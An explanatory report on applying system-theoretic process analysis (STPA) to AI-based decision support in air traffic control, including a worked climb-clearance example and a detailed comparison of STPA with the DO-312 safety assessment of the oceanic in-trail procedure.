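# System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) of AI decision support in air traffic management

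## Air traffic control, learned tools and the STPA method

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, before an accident, how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it for systems in which software and people do much of the controlling, as they do in air traffic management. Air traffic controllers already use programs that warn them when two aircraft are going to come too close. Developers are now building tools that use models fitted to recorded data to generate such warnings, landing and take-off sequences, and suggested reroutes. These tools only advise the controller, who still has to decide what to do and speak to the pilot, so it is not obvious what a method for finding unsafe control can contribute. The answer depends on how air traffic control works and on what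 STPA counts as control.

### Keeping aircraft apart

An air traffic controller issues clearances, which are permissions or instructions to fly a certain level, heading, speed or route. (In STPA, "controller" alone means any controlling element, human or machine.) The work is a loop that starts with surveillance. The magazine Flying lists the main American sources: primary radar, which detects reflections from the airframe; secondary radar, which relies on a reply from the aircraft's transponder; ADS-B, in which the aircraft broadcasts its own position; and multilateration, which fixes a position by comparing when one signal reaches several ground stations. The air traffic controller uses this information to judge where each aircraft will be in a few minutes, then issues a clearance, which the pilot reads back. *Section 4. Radio and Interphone Communications*, part of a standing order of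 the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires the air traffic controller to make sure that the items read back are correct. The international rule, reproduced in *Read-back or Hear-back*, also requires any discrepancy to be corrected immediately. As the aircraft moves, the display updates and the loop repeats.

The separation minimum is the smallest distance allowed between two aircraft. For most American en-route traffic, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets it at 5 nautical miles, and around airports at 3 miles if the radar antenna is less than 40 miles away. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 (about 41,000 feet) and generally 2,000 feet above that. Aircraft need only one kind of separation, so one may fly directly over another if they meet the vertical minimum. Far from radar, such as over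 an ocean, the required spacing is much larger. This gave designers a reason to devise the in-trail procedure, which lets one aircraft climb or descend past another on the same track at reduced spacing.

Two aircraft 4 miles apart at the same level have lost separation, which breaks the rule but usually causes no harm. Air traffic controllers call a predicted loss of separation a conflict, and most of their skill goes into seeing conflicts early and removing them.

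Much of this rests on expectations about what an aircraft will do next. The FAA lets an air traffic controller assign a level to a second aircraft once the first has been cleared to leave it and has visibly begun to move, or has reported leaving. This is too optimistic in severe turbulence, or when the clearance lets the first pilot climb or descend at discretion, so the controller must then wait until the first aircraft is at or passing a level that is the full vertical minimum away from the one it is leaving.

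All of this happens minutes ahead, whereas flow planning happens hours ahead. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook, describe air traffic control as managing two properties of the whole airspace, throughput and safety. If every airline picked its own times and routes, too many aircraft would arrive at Heathrow or Chicago at 5 pm. Flow planners compare expected demand with what a runway or a sector (the block of airspace that one team handles) can take, then hold flights on the ground or reroute them. They do not separate particular pairs of aircraft. A poor flow plan causes harm indirectly, by giving an air traffic controller more traffic than that person can safely handle. A poor separation decision endangers aircraft directly, and few defences remain after it: a conflict alert on the ground, the pilots' own eyes, and TCAS, the airborne system that tells pilots to climb or descend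 when another aircraft is dangerously close.

Members of a sector team often work to different time horizons. A *Final Project Report* from SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, gives the planning controller a horizon of typically 20 to 30 minutes and the tactical controller a short one. The consequences of a "suggested reroute" can therefore be quite different depending on which controller receives it and how long anyone has to notice that it is wrong.

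### What the tools do, and what changes when they learn

Nearly all of this software relies on trajectory prediction, which forecasts an aircraft's position over the coming minutes or hours. A conventional predictor combines the flight plan, performance figures for the aircraft type, the forecast wind and the clearances issued so far. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* describes a version that also uses data transmitted by the aircraft.

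Conflict detection software flags pairs of aircraft whose predicted trajectories come within a set distance of each other. As SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* explains, an air traffic controller normally calls up the tactical tool to check one chosen pair, and it may suggest a turn. Medium-term conflict detection runs automatically and puts a warning in the aircraft's label on the screen. A "what-if" probe tests a clearance that the air traffic controller is considering. According to *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)*, the tactical tool usually predicts conflicts up to 8 minutes ahead. The same article distinguishes medium-term detection, a planning aid meant to even out workload and solve problems early, from the short-term conflict alert, a safety net whose only purpose is safety.

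Arrival sequencing tools propose a landing order and the gaps between aircraft. The order matters because of wake turbulence, the rough air behind a large aircraft. Under one set of FAA rules, a small aircraft needs 6 miles behind a heavy one at the landing threshold but 4 behind a large one, so changing the order can change how long the same group of aircraft takes to land. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) use one such AI-based tool, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, as their worked example.

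Any of these can contain a learned part. Climb rate, for example, determines whether one aircraft gets above another in time. An engineer can calculate it from performance tables and an assumed weight, or fit a model to many thousands of recorded climbs. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes a predictor of climb and descent rates among the use cases in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The fitted model may well be more accurate on average, but nobody wrote down the rule it applies, so nobody can check the code against that rule line by line. Engineers instead have to check whether the recorded flights were correct, complete and representative, and whether the model still performs well on flights that weren't in the data used to fit it. EASA calls the activities that provide confidence in the model "learning assurance".

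A learned tool can therefore give wrong output without malfunctioning. A predictor fitted mostly to winter traffic, for example, would keep returning normal-looking predictions in a heatwave, even though thin hot air makes aircraft climb more slowly. The 2024 guidance covers only models frozen at approval, so the tool stays the same while traffic and weather change. EASA (2026), in a paper for the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists sensitivity to changes in operating context among the ways such software differs from conventional software. It also lists the possibility that operators will trust the output too much or too little.

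EASA classifies applications by how much the software does and how much authority the person keeps.

| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports gathering or analysis of information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically on decisions that the person directs | Full |
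| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, under supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically; the person can override | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with nobody supervising | Not applicable |

Advisory tools belong at Level 1. On a natural reading, a conflict warning is 1A because it analyses information, and a proposed sequence or reroute is 1B. The right-hand column lists authority as "full" for 1A, 1B and 2A, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action, which at Level 1 is always the person. EASA's 2026 paper also has a Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting with an end user or contributing to a decision. A proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA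 (2026) opened for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3.

This classification describes formal authority. It does not measure how often a busy air traffic controller will accept a 1B suggestion without checking it, so two tools at the same level could carry very different risks. According to the EASA conference paper, simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Failures, trees and interactions

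Older methods identify such risks by looking for failures. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a loss of separation, and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a lost radio link, and works forwards through a series of safeguards that may each work or fail. Both can be used to calculate probabilities. Suppose a loss of separation requires that an alert fail and that the air traffic controller miss the conflict, and that each happens once in a thousand conflicts. The fault tree then gives a probability of one in a million per conflict, provided the two failures are independent. If the controller has stopped looking because the alert nearly always works, they are not independent, and the true probability could be as high as one in a thousand.

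Leveson and Thomas also object that methods of this family break the system into parts or events, study these separately and combine the results. This works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and feedback between them is unimportant. The methods also require failures to be random in a way that a probability can describe, and they argue in the handbook that software and people do not meet this condition. Stroeve and colleagues make a milder criticism, that fault trees were developed for physical components that break and have known limits for software and human behaviour. They add that machine learning may aggravate those limits, because safety "is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system" and depends on what surrounds it. An analyst can add an event such as "air traffic controller trusts a wrong prediction" to a fault tree, but has to think of the event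 first and then assign it a probability.

Some accidents leave little to put in the boxes because each part works as specified. In the handbook's account of the Mars Polar Lander, sensors on the landing legs were meant to signal touchdown so that software could cut the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was expected but missing from the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres up. The fault was in the specifications, which left out how the sensors and software would interact.

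A person's action can complete the same pattern. In the handbook's account of a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown in a crosswind left the weight-on-wheels switches inactive, so the safeguard that locks the thrust reversers in flight kept them from deploying. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The power instead drove the aircraft forward, and it ran into a highway embankment.

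### STAMP

Leveson addresses cases like these with STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. It treats safety as an emergent property, meaning one that arises from how a system's parts interact. Keeping a system safe then means enforcing constraints on its behaviour, such as "aircraft must stay at least the separation minimum apart", and an accident happens when control fails to enforce them. Control can fail because a component breaks, a requirement is missing, a report is delayed or two people each think the other is in charge. The handbook counts design features, procedures, regulation and even insurance as forms of control.

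Two methods build on the model. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is used to investigate accidents that have occurred, while STPA is used to identify how accidents could occur. Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. This strong claim needs testing against work by others, because Leveson and Thomas teach the method and the evidence the handbook cites is a set of workshop presentations.

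### The four steps, on one climb

The steps are easiest to follow in a small example. Aircraft A is cruising at flight level 330 and asks for 370. Aircraft B is level at 350 on a route that crosses A's at a shallow angle, and the two will be within 5 miles of each other between four and six minutes from now. If A starts at once and climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, it passes flight level 360 after three minutes, which puts it 1,000 feet above B a minute before they come within 5 miles. If A climbs at only 500 feet per minute, it reaches B's level just as they come within 5 miles, and it is 500 feet above B at minute five, when the two are closest.

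The first step is to define losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system cannot accept, here death, injury or damage to an aircraft. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. The handbook's example, which fits the climb exactly, is that aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight. Whether this hazard leads to a collision, which is the loss, depends on a good deal that no designer controls, such as whether the two flight paths come within a wingspan of each other. Listing "the air traffic controller is distracted" as a hazard would be a mistake, because it names a possible cause and steers the analyst away from the others. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that aircraft must satisfy the minimum separation standards. A further constraint is that, if they do not, someone or something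 must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision.

**The second step is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. For the climb, the air traffic controller is above A's flight crew, the crew is above the aircraft's automation, and the automation is above the engines and control surfaces. The clearance goes down, and the readback comes up along with the position and level on the surveillance display. It is less clear where to put a program that advises the air traffic controller and commands nobody, so analysts have to choose.

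Each controlling element in the diagram has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the thing it controls, held as a mental model by a person or as stored values by a machine. The air traffic controller's process model includes A's level, B's level and, crucially, how fast A will climb. Following the handbook, the analyst derives feedback from the process model by identifying what each controlling element must know to do its job and what could supply that knowledge. Drawing the diagram can therefore expose a flaw before any further analysis, such as a decision that depends on climb rate when nothing in the structure reports it. An arrow for the clearance shows only that a way to send one exists, not that anyone will obey it.

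**Step 3: find unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, sets out four ways in which this can happen, and the analyst tries each of them on every command in the diagram. For "clear A to climb to flight level 370" they give:

- Given when it should not be: the air traffic controller clears A to climb although A cannot get 1,000 feet above B before the two come within 5 miles.
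- Not given when needed: a third aircraft is converging on A at flight level 330, the climb is the way out, and the air traffic controller does not issue it.
- Given too early, too late or out of order: the clearance comes two minutes late, so that A, even at 1,000 feet per minute, reaches B's level at minute four.
- Stopped too soon or applied too long: the air traffic controller halts the climb at flight level 350 because of traffic higher up, and leaves A at B's level.

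The categories overlap a little. The late clearance could go under the first heading instead, as long as it is on the list. The context attached to each entry matters more than its category, because the same clearance is safe at minute zero and unsafe at minute two. The analyst then rewrites each entry as a requirement. The first entry becomes the requirement that the air traffic controller must not clear an aircraft through an occupied level unless vertical separation will exist before horizontal separation ends.

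In step 4, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action could occur or why a safe one could fail to take effect. In one scenario for the unsafe clearance, the air traffic controller believes that aircraft A will climb at 1,000 feet per minute, but A is heavy with fuel on a warm day and manages only 500. The analyst looks for reasons for the false belief. The last few aircraft of that type may have climbed quickly, or the display may show level but not rate of climb.

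The other kind of scenario begins with a correct clearance. A's crew might read it back correctly but spend two minutes on another task before starting the climb. Or a different flight with a similar call sign might take the instruction, and A does not climb. The FAA order tries to prevent this second case by requiring controllers to alert each pilot when similar call signs are on the frequency. An analyst would note the rule and then consider how it might fail when controllers are busy.

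Suppose the air traffic controller has a what-if probe with a learned climb predictor. The probe shows no conflict, because aircraft like A nearly always achieved 1,000 feet per minute in the developers' data. Its average error is within specification. The air traffic controller follows the procedure, consults the probe and issues the clearance, and the aircraft lose separation at minute four. A fault tree with a box for "probe fails" would have nothing to record there, because the probe did not fail. STPA treats this as an ordinary scenario, in which the information feeding a process model has made it diverge from reality, and the analysis leads to specific remedies. The designers could make the probe show a range of climb rates instead of a single answer. Or the procedure could require a time limit in the clearance, which the FAA order already permits. For example, A might have to reach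 flight level 360 within three minutes. The crew, who know what their aircraft weighs, would then judge whether it can climb that fast and could refuse the clearance.

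## STPA and the DO-312 assessment of the oceanic in-trail procedure

Air traffic controllers space aircraft widely over oceans, which often leaves a crew stuck below another aircraft on the same track. Crews want to climb as they burn fuel because a lighter aircraft flies more efficiently at higher levels. The in-trail procedure (ITP) lets them climb past the aircraft above.

In 2008, RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published DO-312, a safety assessment of the procedure. Fleming, Spencer and colleagues (2012) then applied STPA to the same procedure and compared the results in *Safety Assurance in NextGen*, a report for NASA. (NextGen is the US programme to modernise air traffic management.) Both teams studied the same design, so readers can check item by item what STPA added.

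### How the procedure works

The crew needs a display that uses ADS-B, the position broadcasts from other aircraft. It shows which aircraft is in the way (the reference aircraft), how far ahead or behind it is, and how far above or below. Some versions also show a pass or fail against the criteria, but the display recommends nothing. There may be one reference aircraft or two. The crew can ask for the procedure if all of these hold:

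- Its own aircraft can climb or descend at 300 feet per minute or more.
- The reference aircraft is at least 15 nautical miles away and the gap is closing at no more than 20 knots, or it is at least 20 miles away and the gap is closing at no more than 30 knots.
- The two aircraft are no more than 3,000 feet apart in height.
- Their tracks differ by less than 45 degrees.
- The position and speed data for both aircraft are good enough. Each position, for example, must be accurate to half a mile 95% of the time.

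Leveson and Wilkinson (2011), in *A New Approach to Certifying Safety in NextGen*, set out the sequence of steps, and Fleming and colleagues give the detail of the checks:

1. The crew checks the criteria.
2. If they hold, the crew sends a request, usually as a text message over a data link. It gives the level wanted, the identity of each reference aircraft, the distance to it and whether it is in front or behind.
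3. The air traffic controller checks that no other aircraft is in the way and that an ordinary climb clearance would not do. The distance in the request must be at least 15 miles and the difference in speed no more than Mach 0.04. The reference aircraft must not be manoeuvring, and the air traffic controller must not expect it to.
4. The air traffic controller issues the clearance.
5. The crew checks the criteria again and accepts.
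6. The crew climbs without delay, keeps to the required Mach number and to at least 300 feet per minute, and reports reaching the new level.

The designers chose the distances so that the aircraft would stay at least 10 miles apart until they had vertical separation. In the worst case that the criteria allow, an aircraft starts 3,000 feet below the reference aircraft and has to climb to 1,000 feet above it. At 300 feet per minute, that climb takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the gap shrinks by 4.4 miles in that time, from 15 miles to 10.6.

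The air traffic controller's check is weaker than it looks. The controller never measures the gap between the aircraft and relies on the distance that the crew sends. The two sets of criteria also do not match exactly. Mach 0.04 is about 23 knots at cruising levels, so a request at 15 miles with the gap closing at 22 knots would fail the crew's test but pass the controller's.

### Hazards, barriers and targets in DO-312

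DO-312 describes the procedure, sets safety and performance requirements, and specifies rules for the data that aircraft exchange. Its collision risk model calculates the probability that two aircraft overlap along the track, given a model of the wind and errors in position, height and timing. Fleming and colleagues reviewed this model only briefly and assumed that it was right. They criticized the operational safety assessment, which deals with departures from the normal sequence.

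Pilots and air traffic controllers contributed to that assessment in workshops. The analysts went through each action in the procedure and considered what would follow if someone left it out, did it wrongly, or did it out of sequence or in unsuitable conditions. They traced each such event forward to its effects and picked one event in each chain as the "operational hazard". This gave six:

- OH-1: the crew breaks off the manoeuvre.
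- OH-2: the crew carries out a clearance that does not meet the criteria.
- OH-3: the air traffic controller does not accept the request.
- OH-4: the crew rejects a clearance that does not meet the criteria.
- OH-5: the crew rejects a clearance that does meet them.
- OH-6: the crew carries out the manoeuvre incorrectly.

The analysts judged that OH-3, OH-4 and OH-5 had no effect on safety and did not analyze them further. They concentrated on OH-2 and OH-6 and gave less attention to OH-1. Fleming and colleagues question why OH-4 is listed, since a crew that rejects a bad clearance is doing what it should.

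For each remaining hazard, the analysts drew an event tree of what might happen next, with barriers that could prevent harm. One branch starts with an interrupted manoeuvre. Another aircraft is then within 10 miles, then 5, then 1, and finally the crew sees it and acts. The analysts gave the crew an 80% chance of succeeding by eye and a 90% chance by other means. Fleming and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary. They add that the reason for the interruption, which the tree leaves out, could affect whether a crew has time to look outside.

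The event tree determines how often the hazard may occur. DO-312 ranks effects in five classes of severity, each with a target rate, and the target for the worst class is 1 in 100 million per flight hour. The safety objective for a hazard is the smallest value of

target rate for a class of effect ÷ probability that the hazard leads to that effect.

If, as a simplification, only the two barriers above stood between an interrupted manoeuvre and an effect in the worst class, and they were independent, both would fail in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases. The hazard could then occur at 50 times the target rate, or once in 2 million flight hours. The objective depends heavily on these percentages, and a more optimistic estimate of what a crew can see would relax it further.

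### A fault tree for a distance that is too short

The analysts then built fault trees to find the causes of each hazard and allocate the safety objective among them. For human errors, they used workshops held by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, in which experts rated whether each error happened "very often", "often", "rarely" or "very rarely". "Very often" meant 1% to 10% of the time, and "very rarely" meant less than 0.01%.

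One tree concerns a manoeuvre that breaks the distance criterion without the crew or the air traffic controller noticing. The crew does not understand the minimum distance, and the controller either approves the request without having received the distance or receives it and does not notice that it is too short. Assumption AS.40 puts this at no more than "very rare", or fewer than 1 case in 10,000. Under AS.12, the information may be corrupted "often" over high-frequency radio.

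The analyst multiplies the probabilities because both people have to miss the problem. If crews misunderstood the minimum once in every 1,000 requests (an invented figure), the ceiling in AS.40 would allow at most one undetected error in 10 million requests. This holds only if the two errors have separate causes. The procedure uses two distances that are easy to confuse, the 15 miles needed to begin and the 10 miles that must remain during the climb. A training course that mixed them up for both crews and air traffic controllers could produce both errors in the same request.

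Fleming and colleagues object that nobody can verify such probabilities for people, and that the tree does not show designers how to prevent the errors. They also found causes that the analysts had identified but later omitted. A TCAS alert was one reason for listing OH-1, but the fault tree for OH-1 includes only a technical failure and the crew's misuse of traffic information. The analysts had also noted that a crew might skip the recheck, but none of the trees seems to include this. These are lapses in applying the method, and a more careful team could have corrected them without STPA.

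Their deeper objection is to the definition of a hazard as an event that may arise "when the system is in a faulted mode". An analyst who starts from faults will list some that are harmless, such as refusing a valid request, and can overlook dangerous situations in which nothing has failed.

### What the STPA covered

Fleming and colleagues started from death or injury and listed five hazards that could lead to it: an aircraft loses minimum separation, enters an unsafe region of the atmosphere, loses control, enters an unsafe attitude (which includes turbulence severe enough to hurt passengers), or enters a prohibited area. They analysed only the loss of separation, because they judged that the procedure could not lead to the others over an ocean. This could be disputed for turbulence, because the FAA's *ADS-B In Trail Procedures (ITP)* lists avoiding turbulent levels as a benefit, so a wrongly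 refused request could leave an aircraft in rough air. Without the procedure, though, the aircraft would have stayed there anyway.

The STPA control structure has a manager above two air traffic controllers, one of whom hands the airspace over to the other. Below them are the crews of the requesting aircraft and the reference aircraft, and then the aircraft with their ADS-B, TCAS and satellite receivers. The requesting aircraft also has the ITP display. The analysis covers the air traffic controller and the requesting crew as controlling elements, and leaves out the management levels and the commands of the reference crew.

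The air traffic controller has three commands: approve the request, deny it, or tell the crew to abandon the manoeuvre. The crew can carry out the manoeuvre or abandon it. Fleming and colleagues checked each action against the four categories of unsafe control and found nothing unsafe about a denial, since the aircraft stays on its existing path. They then looked for causes of unsafe control throughout the control loop, including the process model, the feedback, the communication channel and the equipment, and reported the full results in ten tables.

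| Causal table | Unsafe control action | Some of the causes listed |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-ATC.1 | Air traffic controller approves when the criteria are not met | Unaware of another in-trail manoeuvre in progress; wrong idea of an aircraft's position or speed; a crew sends no report at a reporting point |
| STPA-ATC.2 | Approves the wrong aircraft | Similar identifiers; mix-up of the requesting and reference aircraft; the wrong crew accepts |
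| STPA-ATC.3 | Approves too early or too late | Belief that an incomplete request is complete; lost messages |
| STPA-ATC.4 | Does not tell the crew to abandon a dangerous manoeuvre | No monitoring after approval; belief that the crew knows more about nearby traffic |
| STPA-ATC.5 | Tells the crew to abandon a manoeuvre needlessly | Discovers a mistake in the clearance and does not check whether it was trivial |
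| STPA-ATC.6 | Gives that instruction too late | Slow updates to the screen; data link delay |
| STPA-FC.1 | Crew starts when the criteria are not met, or flies the wrong climb rate, level or speed | Overestimates its climb performance; believes the display shows all traffic; does not recheck |
| STPA-FC.2 | Starts without approval or out of sequence | Believes the request is approved; believes an old approval is recent; approval arrives on a channel nobody is monitoring |
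| STPA-FC.3 | Does not abandon a dangerous manoeuvre | Waits for an instruction; believes the air traffic controller is watching the traffic |
| STPA-FC.4 | Abandons the manoeuvre needlessly or wrongly | Does not know the regional contingency procedure; reacts to a change on the display |

In table STPA-ATC.4, the air traffic controller relies on the crew to notice danger because the crew has the traffic display, while in table STPA-FC.3 the crew relies on the controller. If both happen on one flight, nobody abandons the manoeuvre, even though no equipment has failed and each person has a plausible reason for waiting. An unclear rule about who is responsible could cause both omissions, so a fault tree that treated them as independent would understate the risk.

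### From a late climb to a time limit

A crew that starts its climb too late is the clearest example of how an unsafe control action leads to a requirement. Suppose the crew gets its clearance, rechecks the criteria, accepts, and then deals with something else before climbing. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the gap to the reference aircraft shrinks by a third of a mile every minute. In the worst case worked out above, the aircraft would end up 10.6 miles apart without the delay, so a two-minute wait would bring them below 10.

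STPA-FC.2 gives several possible causes. The crew may be slow to act, or may think that an old approval is recent. The ADS-B data on the other aircraft may be out of date, or the equipment may supply the criteria data too late. Fleming and colleagues derive three requirements from these causes. The crew must check the criteria after receiving the clearance and immediately before leaving its level. It must start the level change within a fixed time of the clearance, and it must keep track of how much time has passed.

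They leave the time limit to be determined, noting that DO-312 suggests five minutes and that someone should verify this. The teaching slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* contain a similar rule, but its limit runs from the recheck instead of the clearance and is written as X. The starting point matters because a five-minute wait between clearance and climb does no harm if the crew rechecks at the end of it, but if the crew rechecks at once and then waits, the distance between the aircraft could shrink by 1.7 miles.

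### What STPA added

Leveson and Wilkinson compared the two analyses on five unsafe ways a crew could carry out the procedure. STPA identified all five, and DO-312's analysis identified two. Fleming and colleagues compared the two analyses' causes and requirements for a distance error. *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures*, a later paper by Fleming, Leveson and Placke (2013), counts nineteen safety requirements that were in neither DO-312 nor the FAA's interim guidance. The table combines the specific items from these three comparisons.

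| Matter | DO-312 | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Crew carries out a manoeuvre that does not meet the criteria | Identified | Identified |
| Crew does not complete the manoeuvre | Identified | Identified |
| Crew starts without approval | Not identified | Identified; crew must not start before it has a clearance |
| Crew starts too soon, before approval | Not identified | Identified; crew must query a clearance that arrives before it has finished its request |
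| Crew starts too long after approval | Not identified | Identified; time limit, which the crew must track |
| Why a communication error hides a distance that is too short | Corruption of data in transmission | Also confusion between several sources of information, confusion between old and new communication protocols, and slips in speaking or copying |
| What to require about such errors | Assumed limits on their frequency (AS.40 and AS.12) | One channel for the whole exchange; a definition of when a message is complete; current speed, heading and position of every aircraft involved |
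| Reference aircraft departs from its flight plan | Assumed not to happen | Contingency procedure needed, for example for an emergency |

*Safety Assessment of Complex, Software-Intensive Systems* (Leveson, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) describes the gain only as "some additional safety requirements". The count of nineteen is harder to assess because the 2013 paper describes only one of them, the requirement about the reference aircraft.

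In several rows, "not identified" means that the item was missing from the hazard analysis, though DO-312 itself may include it. The procedure already requires the crew to climb without delay, and DO-312 contains the five-minute figure. DO-312 also requires the air traffic controller to check that the reference aircraft isn't expected to manoeuvre. A crew that detects a dangerous reduction in distance must follow the regional contingency procedure, which would cover some cases of a reference aircraft slowing down, provided the crew notices. DO-312 has no instructions for the reference crew or the controller if the reference aircraft has an emergency halfway through the procedure, so this seems to be a real addition.

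The in-trail procedure creates a new way for a crew to climb without a clearance by mistake, because the crew's display may show that every criterion is met before anyone on the ground has agreed to the climb. A defender of DO-312 could argue that climbing without a clearance is a danger on every flight, and that an assessment of a new procedure need not repeat the long-standing rules against it. That is a fair point about scope, but it does not account for the risk the display adds.

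The difference in method explains only part of the difference in results. DO-312's analysts were supposed to consider actions performed out of sequence, which is close to STPA's timing category and should have led them to a climb before approval. They either did not think of it or dropped it when they reduced the chains of events to six hazards. STPA has no such reduction, and every entry in its table of unsafe control actions becomes a constraint. This may explain more of STPA's advantage here than its theory of accidents does.

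### Numbers that STPA did not supply

The STPA takes nearly all its numbers from DO-312. Fleming and colleagues wrote their results as a specification in which the goals and safety constraints lead to design decisions. The design level uses DO-312's 15- and 20-mile criteria, its figures for the accuracy of the position data, and the delays it permits in processing that data (1.575 seconds for the other aircraft's position and 4.575 seconds for the crew's own). STPA can show that the crew must know the distance to the reference aircraft, but showing that 15 miles is enough requires a model of speeds, errors and winds.

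The STPA analysis does not rank its findings either. It lists both a slow screen and a crew that climbs without permission as causes or actions to control, so a manager who could fund only one change would get no help choosing between them. DO-312's severity classes and target rates do provide a ranking, but its reliability depends on the estimates used to produce it.

DO-312's approach also leads to numerical requirements for equipment. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson quotes one for the ITP display, under which an undetected wrong closing speed must appear less than once in 1,000 flight hours. She objects that nobody can verify such a requirement until after a loss. That seems too strong for this figure, since about 3,000 hours of realistic testing without an error would support it with 95% confidence. Her objection is much stronger for another of her examples,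 which requires that unintended braking of all the wheels during take-off occur fewer than 5 times in a billion flights. Supporting that with the same confidence would take 600 million flights without the fault. The objection also holds for AS.40, since controllers who know they are being tested may not behave as they do on a real night shift.

### How much the comparison can prove

Leveson developed STPA, Fleming and Spencer worked with her at MIT, and the fourth author, Wilkinson, worked at Honeywell. They carried out the STPA analysis, criticised DO-312 and judged the comparison themselves. They also had DO-312's description of the procedure, its criteria and its list of hazards. A second team starting from a finished analysis would probably find something new by any method. A fairer test would have given another team the same document and the same number of hours to extend the fault trees.

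Fleming and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They describe their specification as an example based on possibly incomplete information, and say that nobody outside their group and no expert on the procedure had reviewed it. They ran short of time and resources. They also write that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can be complete. The 2013 paper by Fleming and colleagues claims, like the STPA handbook, that STPA costs less, but it does not report how many hours the analysis of the in-trail procedure took.

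An expert reviewer might have challenged some of the requirements. One requires the air traffic controller to have current positions and speeds for every aircraft involved, with "current" meaning much less than five minutes old. The procedure exists because controllers of oceanic airspace have limited access to such information, so the requirement may rule out using the procedure in the airspace it was designed for.

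Another requirement forbids the crew to use the ITP display once the climb has begun. This is sensible because the aircraft will come closer together than the starting criteria allow, and a crew that saw this might abandon the manoeuvre unnecessarily, which is a cause in STPA-FC.4. But the display is also the crew's best source of information about the gap to the reference aircraft, and without it the crew is less likely to notice a real danger, as in STPA-FC.3. DO-312 includes a note that automation could help crews notice a shrinking gap. Fleming and colleagues repeat this note in their own design section without reconciling it with the ban.

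The STPA analysts criticise DO-312 because every measure against human error is another procedure for people to follow. Their own specification is open to the same complaint. It has six requirements for the ITP equipment and 51 for the air traffic controller and the crew. A few of the 51 call for information or a way of measuring elapsed time, but most tell someone to verify, monitor or report something. Two of the stated goals are that the procedure must not add to the crew's workload or the controller's, but nobody measured whether these requirements would meet them.

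Leveson and Wilkinson state that their criticism of DO-312 "does not mean that ITP is unsafe", because many other activities help to ensure safety. *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* (2013), an outside assessment for the FAA, does not settle the dispute over DO-312 because it examined a different application, interval management.

### The procedure in service

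Airline crews were already flying the procedure while this argument went on. According to an FAA paper, the agency's trial with United Airlines began in August 2011. AIN's *FAA Extends Pacific In-trail Procedures Evaluation* (2012) reports that the trial involved 12 Boeing 747-400s flying between the US West Coast and Australia and New Zealand, and that the FAA extended it to August 2013. In September 2012, the FAA added an appendix on the procedure to its advisory circular *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Operations* (2012).

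For *Progression of Human Factors Considerations for the In-Trail Procedure*, Cardosi and Lennertz (2016) interviewed 16 United pilots and five air traffic controllers at Oakland in January 2016, following up on similar interviews in 2013. Crews had made only about five requests a month in Oakland's airspace in 2015, and pilots reported that controllers approved about half of their requests. That suggests some 30 manoeuvres a year, which would total five hours at ten minutes each. With targets of 1 in 100 million flight hours, a clean record over such a period is almost no evidence of which analysis was better, or of whether any of the nineteen extra requirements would have prevented an accident.

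The interviews show which misunderstandings occurred. In 2013, air traffic controllers tended to confuse the procedure with a different climb and descent procedure that uses another form of ADS. They turned down some requests because the reference aircraft did not belong to United, a mistake that training later corrected. One captain disliked the procedure because he thought it made the crew responsible for separation, when in fact the controller remains responsible. STPA directs an analyst to look for process-model errors of this general kind, whereas a rating of "very rare" would not have helped anyone anticipate them.

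Their main effect, however, was that people did not use the procedure. Fleming and colleagues had left the corresponding cells of their tables empty because separation is not lost when a crew never climbs or an air traffic controller refuses a request. DO-312's analysts had listed the refused request as OH-3 and set it aside for the same reason. Both teams were right about safety, but their analyses gave little warning of the problem that most limited the benefits. STPA could have addressed this problem if the analysts had defined missing those benefits as a loss, which the method allows.

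Cardosi and Lennertz also describe an interaction that is absent from the STPA. To approve a request, Oakland's air traffic controllers had to override their conflict probe, presumably because it applied the normal, larger spacing. A controller who overrides the warning every time could easily override one about a third aircraft as well. By 2016 the FAA planned to change the software so that the override would be unnecessary. Fleming and colleagues' control structure has no conflict probe, and none of the causal tables mentions one. STPA examines only the interactions between components included in the control structure. If the probe had been included, tracing feedback to the air traffic controller would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

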